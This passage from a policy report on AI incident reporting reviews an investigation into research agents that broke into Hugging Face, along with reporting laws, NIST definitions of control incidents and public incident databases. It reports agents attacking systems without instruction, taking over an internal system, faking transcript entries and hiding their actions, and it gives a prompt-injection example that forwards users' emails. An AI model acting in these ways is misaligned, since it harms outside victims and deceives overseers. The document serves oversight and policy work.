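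Hugging Face did not complain publicly about the timing, and its chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. But it did criticise AI companies in general, because the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked its requests when it tried to analyse the attack. The safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face had to run an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers to work through more than 17,000 recorded events.

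METR faced the same kind of obstacle when it used GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI switched off the cybersecurity restrictions for METR. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face special access to its models, but only after the two companies had established who was behind the attack. Victims need such access in the first hours, before they know whom to ask. Developers could approve hospitals, banks and other likely targets in advance.

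### Investigation by invitation

OpenAI did not have to invite METR and Redwood. Thirty-six days after its first announcement, the public could compare a 37-page report from the company with a 91-page report from outsiders who had read the agents' reasoning. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

But the quality of the investigation depended on OpenAI's continued cooperation. The original plan was for two days on site. For the first two visits, the investigators worked mainly from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of an intrusion. After they said this selection was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. METR says the extra visits led it to expand and revise its findings significantly. If OpenAI had declined, the investigators could only have published the weaker version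 of their findings with a warning attached.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, except for the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR says the published report leaves out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the omissions noted in the report. Readers have to trust METR on this because they cannot see the private version.

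Investigators who work by invitation have a conflict of interest, because their findings may affect whether developers invite them in future. To its credit, METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging other developers from letting outsiders in, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Air accident investigators do not have this conflict, because an airline cannot refuse the next investigation.

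OpenAI's account of its own failures received less outside scrutiny than the agents' behaviour did. METR did not see the company's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI and its lawyers. OpenAI is therefore the only source for why staff let the test continue on 27 June, an explanation that could help every other developer's security team.

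GovAI recommends that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and specify which records developers must keep. Requiring investigations would ensure that they take place, but it might make staff less candid, and the investigators relied on conversations with OpenAI's researchers to understand the data. Developers could address some of the weaknesses sooner by agreeing on standard terms before the next incident. These terms could let investigators choose the dates, examine how the company handled its alerts, and take disputes over redactions to someone who works for neither side.

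## Reporting AI incidents to governments: California, New York, the European Union and Washington

OpenAI decided what to tell the public about the Hugging Face breach and which outsiders could investigate it. Governments have begun to limit that discretion. California and the European Union already require developers to report some AI incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The United States has no such federal law, but in October 2026 the federal government told developers to report incidents.

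### What the three laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

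- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

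A catastrophic risk is a danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of several ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. Only the deception category can produce an early warning, because it applies even if nobody has been hurt, but it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke such behavior.

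The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further, and also covered cases where a model acted without a user's request, if this gave clear evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. Amendments agreed with the governor largely replaced this with California's definitions, but kept a 72-hour reporting deadline, which is much shorter than California's. According to Matias and Zhang, the law also sets up an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the rules.

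The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does so. That is a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, the companies behind these models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

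- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, replaces "undue delay" with fixed deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. They can send the basic facts first, update them every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta declined in 2025.

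| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | Much as in California | Only as background to a serious incident |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new state office | The AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

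California's law covers models that a developer uses only internally, and the largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The EU's position is less clear, because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the code asks developers to manage risks throughout a model's life.

Other developers learn very little from these reports. California exempts them from public-records requests. The state may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. From 2027 it must publish an annual summary without company names, but if even the Hugging Face breach did not count, the first summary may contain almost nothing. EU officials must protect trade secrets too, and GovAI points out that the EU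 doesn't require developers to share their lessons with the rest of the industry.

### The Hugging Face breach under each law

California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold. Nobody was injured, and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion, so three of the four categories did not apply.

The deception category is harder to rule out. METR found faked entries in some of the agents' transcripts, and investigators found that the agents had tried to hide what they had done, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. The behaviour must also have shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents working together to break into a real company could reasonably meet that standard, but the developer judges this first and has an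 incentive to read the law narrowly.

New York's law was not yet in force, but it would probably have led to the same result as California's because the definitions are so similar. The version the legislature first passed might well have covered the breach, since nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, although California did not require such a notice. A break-in at another company fits the code's description of a serious cybersecurity breach, and the five-day deadline, counted from OpenAI's discovery of its role on 20 July, would have been 25 July. But the company could have argued that the exclusion for research covered most of the agents, because they ran on an unreleased research model. The Commission also could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August, after the breach.

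The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would set a lower threshold and require reports to the Commerce Department within seven days. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) dates the bill to 25 June. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists the events it would cover, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight, theft of a model's weights, and dangerous capabilities in hacking or weapons. The department would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases and could share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

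On 5 July, OpenAI discovered the takeover of one of its internal systems, which it might have had to report under a lower threshold. The attack on Hugging Face began six days later. The next table applies each law's deadline to both discoveries, as if the law had covered them.

| Deadline | Report on the internal takeover due | Report on the Hugging Face breach due |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 8 July | 23 July |
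| EU code, 5 days | 10 July | 25 July |
| House bill, 7 days | 12 July | 27 July |
| California, 15 days | 20 July | 4 August |

A report filed by 8 or 10 July would have reached officials before the attack and just after OpenAI resumed the tests. An official who understood it could have asked what had changed since the takeover. California's deadline would have expired a week after the attack ended. But even the 72-hour deadline does not help if the law does not cover the takeover, or if nobody reads the report for a week.

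### Washington demands immediate disclosure

On 4 October 2026, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal policy on AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence", or SI. Five days later the Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, in a statement first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Anthropic's visa applications had prompted the demand, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

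The Force called disclosure a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays press reports of the Force's statement, the Force did not say how the government would check compliance or punish a company that failed to report. The Force also has no authority from Congress, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

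The administration has other ways to pressure companies. Emil Michael, a senior defence official and a vice chair of the Force, has threatened to use powers that include export controls, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Another vice chair says in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* that the Force will work with the Justice Department and other agencies to enforce existing criminal and civil law. Developers have good reason to take such threats seriously, but they can't tell from them which incidents they must report or by when.

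The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and gave Michael the job of building a reporting system. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* quotes the White House as saying developers would report "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". A jailbreak that makes a model swear and one that makes it explain nerve agents would both fit that description, so the system will need a much narrower definition. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI.

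### What counts as a control incident

The next day, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gave a more careful definition. Its ten voluntary practices, from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

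The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise the means of human oversight or the explicit or implied limits its operator set on the task. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

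These definitions cover much more than the California law does:

| Event | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal system | Yes | No outside victim is necessary |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Nobody had told them to attack it |
| Anthropic's model submits real visa applications | Probably | Its task was to use a practice form |
| A hacker plants an instruction that makes an agent steal files | No | Someone directed the action |

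In a cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target, while in a control incident an AI system is the source. The agencies add that an AI agent can cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or contacting someone outside the company.

The line between an incident and a near miss is less clear. In the earlier payroll example, the agent's login failed, but the attempt may have broken an implied limit on its task. One company might call this an incident and another a near miss. The label matters little while reporting is voluntary, because the agencies want to hear about both, but it would matter a great deal if a law required reports only of incidents.

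The practices also address several problems from the summer. According to National Law Review's summary, before restarting an agent, a company should check that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding the internal takeover, and the agents were back on the internet the day after that. Under the practices, investigators should also check their findings with other people and with models from a different family, whereas METR relied on a model that had taken part in the attack.

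After an incident, a company should first notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it used only to reach others. The company should then make any reports the law requires, after which it can voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA what the agent did without permission and why. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, even though they are not legal guidance. If a company ignores them, a plaintiff could therefore cite them in a lawsuit, or an insurer could ask about them in a questionnaire.

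TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, criticises the practices for concentrating on the companies that run the tests and for excluding attacks that use planted instructions. The article says four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party.

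The criticism is only partly fair. Under the practices, developers should set up channels for outsiders to report incidents, and share timelines and transcripts with the people handling a victim's response. But the article is right that a victim should keep its own records, because an agent may be able to alter the developer's logs but will find it harder to alter those of every system it touches. Excluding cases of planted instructions makes sense for research into why agents misbehave, but a victim needs a warning whether or not a hacker was behind the agent.

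### What has followed

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the Force, said on 17 October that it was considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that at a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. The administration had not announced any compulsory rule by mid-November.

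At the November meeting, officials also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report any attacks by agents without fear of legal consequences. Constantin (2026) noted in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that the 2015 cybersecurity law that protects some of this sharing was about to expire.

NIST is working on more detailed guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. It also plans to set up a community where organisations can exchange lessons, and to examine what technical evidence an AI incident report should contain. These steps are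 sensible because a reporting system needs shared categories and NIST has experience writing them.

In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It was still a bill on 9 November, when Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) appeared. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two kinds of liability. A company would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking. A developer could face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.

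The bill would give developers more reason to prevent incidents, but the published descriptions mention no duty to report them. It could discourage reporting, because a report about an agent's hacking skills is good evidence that the developer knew about them.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reviewed the US state and EU rules in September 2026, before the federal demand. It observed that the public had learned of the recent incidents through independent researchers, government testers, victims and the developers' own announcements. None had come to light through the reporting laws. GovAI recommends that governments:

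1. require reports of near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. make it easier to attribute an action to a particular agent;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports; and
7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

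The internal takeover of 5 July shows why the law should cover near misses and incidents during testing. It was only a near miss in terms of harm to outsiders, and it happened during a test. A law that excludes either category would not have covered the clearest warning before the attack.

Independent investigations and preserved data are each of limited use without the other. METR and Redwood were able to correct OpenAI's explanation of the attack only because OpenAI gave them access and still had most of the records. GovAI says the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered. An investigator with legal powers could ask those questions, but would still be unable to answer them if the developer had already deleted the logs.

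Neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police could tell at first whose AI agent was responsible. If agents carried a reliable identifier, victims could contact the developer at once. An agent trying to hide might remove its identifier, so identification would work better for accidental form submissions than for break-ins.

The last recommendation deals with what happens after a report. A regulator with a copy of OpenAI's repair plan could have questioned the company's decision to restart the tests on 7 July. It could also have warned other developers that agents were using improvised message boards to cooperate. No existing law requires anyone to pass on such a warning.

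### The Forum's objections

The Frontier Model Forum opposes mandatory reporting of every near miss. Its paper on sharing and reporting appeared in May 2026, before the breach and GovAI's brief, but its three main objections apply to GovAI's proposals.

One objection to broad definitions is that they produce so many reports that officials miss the important ones. The Frontier Model Forum adds that vague definitions lead companies to report different things, so nobody can compare the results. Excessive reporting is a real danger for AI because a large test may produce thousands of minor rule-breaking actions in a night. If ten developers each reported 1,000 of these a month and each report took half an hour to read, the agency would need more than 30 analysts for the reading alone.

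Experience in aviation and medicine suggests that large numbers of reports are manageable. NASA handles more than 100,000 a year, but it has trained staff to read them, and pilots have already decided that each event is worth reporting. Drug regulators set longer deadlines for reporting mild reactions than serious ones.

An AI law could similarly require a prompt report whenever an agent gets into a system outside its task, even one belonging to the developer, and a quarterly count of failed attempts. This definition would be narrow enough to apply consistently and would still have covered the 5 July takeover. Developers could share everything else voluntarily, as the Forum prefers.

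The Forum also argues that short deadlines produce unreliable reports. OpenAI's experience supports this, since METR later corrected its first account of the agents' motive.

But OpenAI did not need to know the motive to report that the agents had broken in. The EU code and the House bill both let a company send the known facts first and add to them later. This answers most of the Forum's objection, provided that the authority doesn't punish a company for an honest mistake in its first report. The objection would be fair if companies had to give a complete explanation within 72 hours, rather than a page of facts.

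The third objection is that a legal reporting requirement could make voluntary sharing between companies less useful. Suppose company A tells the other members of the Forum how an agent escaped its test environment. Company B tries the same method and finds that its own agents can escape too. If the law treats B's finding as a reportable incident, B has a reason not to run the test.

Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring companies to report events, but not weaknesses they find by testing. B would have to report an agent that escaped without being instructed to, but not a deliberate test of whether it could. The law should also say that sharing information neither creates a duty to report nor removes one. Otherwise companies could avoid a compulsory report by telling the Forum about the incident first.

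The drawback of this approach is that the government would learn that a test had found a dangerous capability only if the company volunteered it, and such findings are some of the most useful early-warning data available. The House bill would require companies to report dangerous capabilities, which would give officials more information but also give companies a reason not to look for them. The best compromise is probably to require certain tests by law, so that a company can't avoid a report by not testing.

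### Whether a safe harbour would help

A useful report explains what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer points out that the same details can help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor establish what the company knew.

An example shows how this could defeat a reporting law. Imagine that California extended SB 53 to near misses but kept its maximum fine of $1 million for each violation. A developer has a near miss and believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the same weakness will later lead to a $50 million lawsuit. It expects to lose that lawsuit 40 per cent of the time if it stays silent, and 70 per cent of the time if the plaintiff can use its report. Filing the report therefore adds an expected cost of:

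10% × (70% − 40%) × $50 million = $1.5 million

This is more than the maximum fine, so staying silent is cheaper even if the state is certain to find out. If a safe harbour keeps the report out of court, the report may still lead the plaintiff's lawyers to other evidence, which raises the developer's chance of losing from 40 to 45 per cent. The expected cost of reporting then falls to $250,000, and the developer does better to report if the state catches more than one in four companies that stay silent.

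A safe harbour therefore works best with a penalty for not reporting. Kolt and colleagues propose one for developers that take part in a reporting scheme set up by law. For a voluntary scheme, they suggest that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. A developer that withheld reports would lose money even if no reporting law applied, but only if someone found out.

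The protection should cover the report, not the conduct it describes. A victim such as Hugging Face could still sue over a break-in and ask for the original logs, but could not use the developer's report as an admission of fault. Pilots' reports to NASA have similar protection.

This approach would not fully reassure a developer, because the logs may reveal almost as much as the report, and a confidential report may leak. If lawmakers instead protected the underlying evidence, a company could report an incident to keep that evidence out of court, and the people it harmed would lose evidence they need so that the industry could learn. GovAI's suggestion to try safe harbours on a small scale first is therefore a good one. A trial could show whether companies report more near misses and whether victims find it harder to prove their cases.

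The AI Agent Accountability Act makes the choice more urgent, because prosecutors could use a developer's own report as evidence of what the developer knew. Congress could bar this use if the developer fixes the problem promptly, a protection similar to the time-limited one suggested earlier for SAFE.

The federal process has so far done little to separate incident reporting from enforcement. The Force wants early warnings from developers, but according to NDTV it also plans a law enforcement committee that includes the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. Aviation solved the same problem by having pilots send their reports to NASA instead of the FAA, which can penalize them.

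NIST would be a better recipient than the Force because it sets standards and does not prosecute anyone. Wei and Heim, who compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, also discuss how systems run by regulators differ from those run by other government agencies. But under the October practices, voluntary reports go to the NSA as well, and National Law Review notes that the practices do not address legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. Companies would need clear limits on which agencies could see their reports and for what purposes.

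The Force can't create that protection by itself. The Justice Department could promise not to base federal prosecutions on voluntary reports, similar to the FAA's promise to pilots, but this would not bind private plaintiffs or state prosecutors. Only Congress could bind them nationwide. It seems unlikely to grant companies much protection soon, since Hawley told a Senate hearing that companies should not be able to say their products might be out of control and then avoid responsibility for the harm.

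### Incidents beyond the largest developers

All these proposals depend largely on a few developers reporting their own failures. The Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, argues that this leaves out much of the danger. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang describe University of Toronto research, published in June 2026, which showed that openly available models could power a worm (a program that spreads from one computer to another) that adapted its strategy as it went.

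Laws based on computing power can miss models capable of harm. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold but only halfway to California's. A smaller model may fall below both and still do damage if someone gives it passwords, a web browser and a task to do unsupervised. Matias and Zhang therefore want regulators to judge risk by how independently an agent acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

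Open models are another difficulty because anyone can download one and run it on their own computers. If a small accounting firm does this and its agent breaks into a clinic's computer systems, only the firm has the logs, and the model's developer may never hear about it. SB 53 does not require the firm to report the incident, because it did not train the model. Matias and Zhang recommend collecting reports from everyone in the supply chain, including the businesses that build and run agents.

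They also doubt that developers' reports will be reliable. Companies may avoid reporting under the RAISE Act because of the consequences, and models trained by trial and error may learn to mislead investigators. There are no agreed standards for reporting AI incidents or analysing them afterwards. They want New York to make reporting less burdensome and to set strong rules on conflicts of interest.

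The Forum's warning about too many reports is strongest for agent tools. Matias and Zhang say that companies and individuals had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of them by early 2026. It would be unreasonable to require every business that uses one to notify the state within 72 hours of each mistake. A better scheme would require reports only of serious events, such as an agent breaking into someone else's system, and let anyone report other problems voluntarily.

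California already has part of such a scheme. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from both developers and the public, although it must review only the developers' reports. The clinic could therefore report the break-in even if the accounting firm said nothing, but the harm would almost certainly fall below the law's threshold. The clinic would also have to know that an AI agent was responsible, and it might have only an internet address and a time. GovAI's recommendation on attribution therefore matters at least as much for these cases as for the largest developers.

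## Public AI incident databases, the OECD and channels between states

If the clinic in the last example discovers the break-in, it can tell a journalist as well as the state. Once a newspaper has printed the story, anyone can submit it to a public database without asking the accounting firm or the model's developer. Outsiders can learn a good deal from news reports, court filings, victims' accounts and their own tests of AI products. But they can't record an incident that nobody outside the company has noticed. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was in Anthropic's records for 72 days before the company found it, and outsiders couldn't have learned of it from the news any sooner.

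### How a news story becomes an incident record

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which relies on human editors. The editors distinguish between reports and incidents, as Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. A report is a source document, such as a news article or court filing. An incident is the editors' short account of one event, with a number and links to every report about it.

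For example, a reader might submit a newspaper story about a hospital whose AI system recommended the wrong dose of a drug and injured a patient. An editor checks the submission's title, author, date and full text against the original, then searches the database for the hospital, the product and any distinctive phrases. *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents*, by Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson, describes a tool that three students at Oregon State University built to help with this search. The tool compares a new report with the existing records and returns the most similar incident.

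If the event is new, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and names the developer, the organisation that used the system and whoever was harmed. When the patient sues a month later, the editor files coverage of the lawsuit under the same incident. If the same system makes the same kind of mistake at another hospital, for much the same reasons, the editor records a new incident and marks it as a variant of the first.

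The editor also has to decide whether AI mattered, by judging whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Nobody at the database investigates whether the newspaper got its facts right, which is why many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

The database accepts near misses, which it calls "near harm", but only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, while one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. In the earlier payroll example, the failed login would probably qualify because the supplier had happened to change its password. An agent stopped by its developer's own safeguards would probably not qualify, although other developers could learn a lot from how close it came to causing harm.

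### What a rising count means

The AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By the end of July 2026 its incident numbering had reached 1618. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the editors added 148 incidents between May and July, compared with 108 in the three months to January, according to Atherton's earlier edition. This 37 per cent rise in added incidents does not necessarily mean that AI was doing 37 per cent more harm.

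Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, accounts for at least 15 of the 148. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around its election and searched the local press for older cases that the foreign media had missed. Seven of the 15 happened before May. Without the Kosovo entries, the rise would have been 23 per cent, so one editor's interest in the country accounts for more than a third of it. The earlier batch may also have contained clusters, so 23 per cent may not be the true figure either.

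Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Some entries also appear long after the incident. The same batch includes the reported failure of Google's earthquake alerts to warn millions of people in Turkey in February 2023, more than three years earlier. The work on Kosovo was still worth doing because it preserved cases that few people abroad would otherwise have seen.

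The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, relies more on automation. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on a commercial collection of news articles called Event Registry and groups articles that cover the same event. The OECD lists about 19,565 incidents and hazards, roughly 12 times the number in the AI Incident Database at the end of July 2026.

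Much of that difference comes from what each collection counts. The OECD's monitor also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. In one entry, its software classified the funding and development of AI-enabled weapons as a hazard because the danger was credible but had not yet harmed anyone. An editor at the AI Incident Database would need a specific event before recording an incident. The monitor prints the software's reasoning beside the label, so readers can at least see why an entry is there.

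The OECD notes that incidents have received more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can happen at once. If newspapers publish 1,000 stories about AI in one month, 50 of them about incidents, the share is 5 per cent. If they publish 3,000 in a month a year later, 90 of them about incidents, the number of incident stories has risen by 80 per cent but the share has fallen to 3 per cent. Neither figure measures how often AI systems cause harm, because neither is adjusted for how much people use them.

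### From reports to causes

Even with a large collection of incidents, explaining them requires analysis. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes two kinds of analysis, one that reconstructs the causes of a single incident and one that looks for patterns across many. According to the paper, both are at an early stage for AI.

A fault tree is one way to do the first. The analyst starts with the harm and works backwards through the events that had to combine to produce it. The hospital's patient received the wrong dose because the system recommended it and the nurse did not catch it. The system may have recommended it because the patient's record gave the wrong weight, or because the model misread the correct weight. In 2024 work that the paper describes, Mylius used language models to suggest such causes from incident reports.

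Newspaper reports usually describe the outcome of an incident but few of its underlying causes. The reporter knows that the patient fell ill and perhaps that the nurse trusted the screen, but the hospital and the developer hold the records that would show whether the cause was a wrong weight or a misreading. A language model can suggest plausible causes, but someone with access to the logs would still have to check them.

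Public data is better suited to studying patterns across incidents. Researchers have compared the risks that developers say they expect with the harms that people report, and have studied how organisations respond to incidents. Public databases are also one of the few places where anyone compares companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that every reporting duty it examined required a single company or public body to report on its own systems, and that none required anyone to combine reports from different providers.

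### The OECD's common form

To combine reports, people have to record the same facts in the same way. The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 fields, seven of them compulsory, and covers hazards as well as incidents. Governments can adapt it to their own laws. The European and international standards bodies ETSI and ISO have considered building on it. Standards based on the framework could matter more than direct use of it, because companies often follow such standards even when no law requires it.

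The framework covers incidents ranging from human rights violations to injuries caused by robots. Security specialists find it too general, according to *Safety and security are not the same*, an article on the OECD's website that gives its authors' own views. When an attacker is involved, the people handling the incident need to know how easily someone else could repeat the attack, how many attackers already know about it, and whether other products contain the same weak component. The framework does not include these details.

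The answers affect what responders should do. Suppose a pattern of make-up hides people from a brand of security camera. If burglars already share the pattern online, the manufacturer should warn every customer. But if only one researcher knows it, a public warning would mostly help burglars, so the manufacturer should fix the camera first. Responders can't distinguish these two cases using a form that records only the harm.

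The article suggests either leaving security incidents out of the framework or adding extra questions that appear only when an attacker may be involved. Adding questions is the better choice because at first nobody may know whether there was an attacker. Asking everyone for the details of an attack would also be a mistake. For example, a camera system can fail to recognise people with certain features as human without anyone having attacked it, and questions about exploits would distract from the people harmed.

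### FLARE-AI: one report for several recipients

Editors of public databases work from published material, but a researcher who has just found a flaw that is not yet public has to decide whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting forms and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to had not known that some of the forms existed.

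Those who do know about the forms have to answer different questions on each. Suppose a researcher finds that a hidden instruction on a web page makes assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI forward their users' private emails. To report it to all three companies, CERT and MITRE, she has to complete five forms with about 45 required fields in total. If she tells only one company, the other two may never learn of the problem. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass such reports to competitors, though any exchange through the Frontier Model Forum would be hard for outsiders to see.

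FLARE-AI, which the team presented in June 2026, is an open-source form that sends one report on to existing recipients like these, so that she need not complete a separate form for each. Researchers at MIT, Northeastern, Harvard and Hugging Face led the work, with colleagues from Stanford, Princeton, CERT, Google and the AI Incident Database, among others. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

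- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the researcher answers yes to the last question, the normal process stops, because possessing the evidence may itself be a crime, and the form shows which authorities to contact. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. The researcher must complete six fields and can complete up to 30. Developers particularly want to know the model's version and how the researcher accessed it, since the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product.

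Once she has named the three assistants, the software suggests recipients for the report: their developers and suitable security centres and databases. She chooses among them, and the software sends each one the same report in a format their computers can read and sort. She can also download the report without sending it. By default the system keeps no copy, so an attacker who broke in would not find a store of unrepaired flaws.

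Recipients may still leak details of a dangerous flaw, and the risk grows with each additional recipient. A researcher who finds such a flaw would do better to report it first to the developers and one security centre, and to the public databases after it is fixed.

The team has done only limited testing of the form. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and the team then changed confusing terms and added missing options. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Several of the organisations that helped design it have promised to connect their systems to it, including CERT, MITRE, the OECD, Hugging Face, the AI Incident Database and the three developers. The June paper gives no figures on actual use.

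FLARE-AI also does not satisfy any legal duty, since it does not prepare reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office. Nor can it protect researchers from legal action by a developer. Longpre and colleagues consider such protection essential for researchers who act in good faith.

### A closed exchange for security incidents

MITRE, which holds the airlines' pooled data in ASIAS, runs a similar scheme for sharing data on AI incidents. Trusted contributors receive the data in anonymised form, so a bank whose AI system has been attacked can tell others about the method without being publicly named.

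Its form is much longer than the public ones. Longpre and colleagues compared them:

| Form | Compulsory fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Route to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| OECD | 7 | 29 | No | Yes |
| MITRE | 15 | 53 | No | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | No |

Here, "anonymous" means that the person filing a report can withhold their name from whoever receives it. MITRE wants to know who is reporting but hides their identity from the other members, much as NASA does with pilots. MITRE can then ask the reporter follow-up questions, which the AI Incident Database often can't do when a reader submits a report anonymously.

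MITRE's long form suits a bank's security team, which has the logs and is paid to study them, but it would put off most members of the public. The AI Incident Database and MITRE therefore collect different things, and a single form would probably serve neither well. A shared core of fields, as FLARE-AI and the OECD intend, would at least let someone find the same event in both.

### The Athens Roundtable on serious incidents

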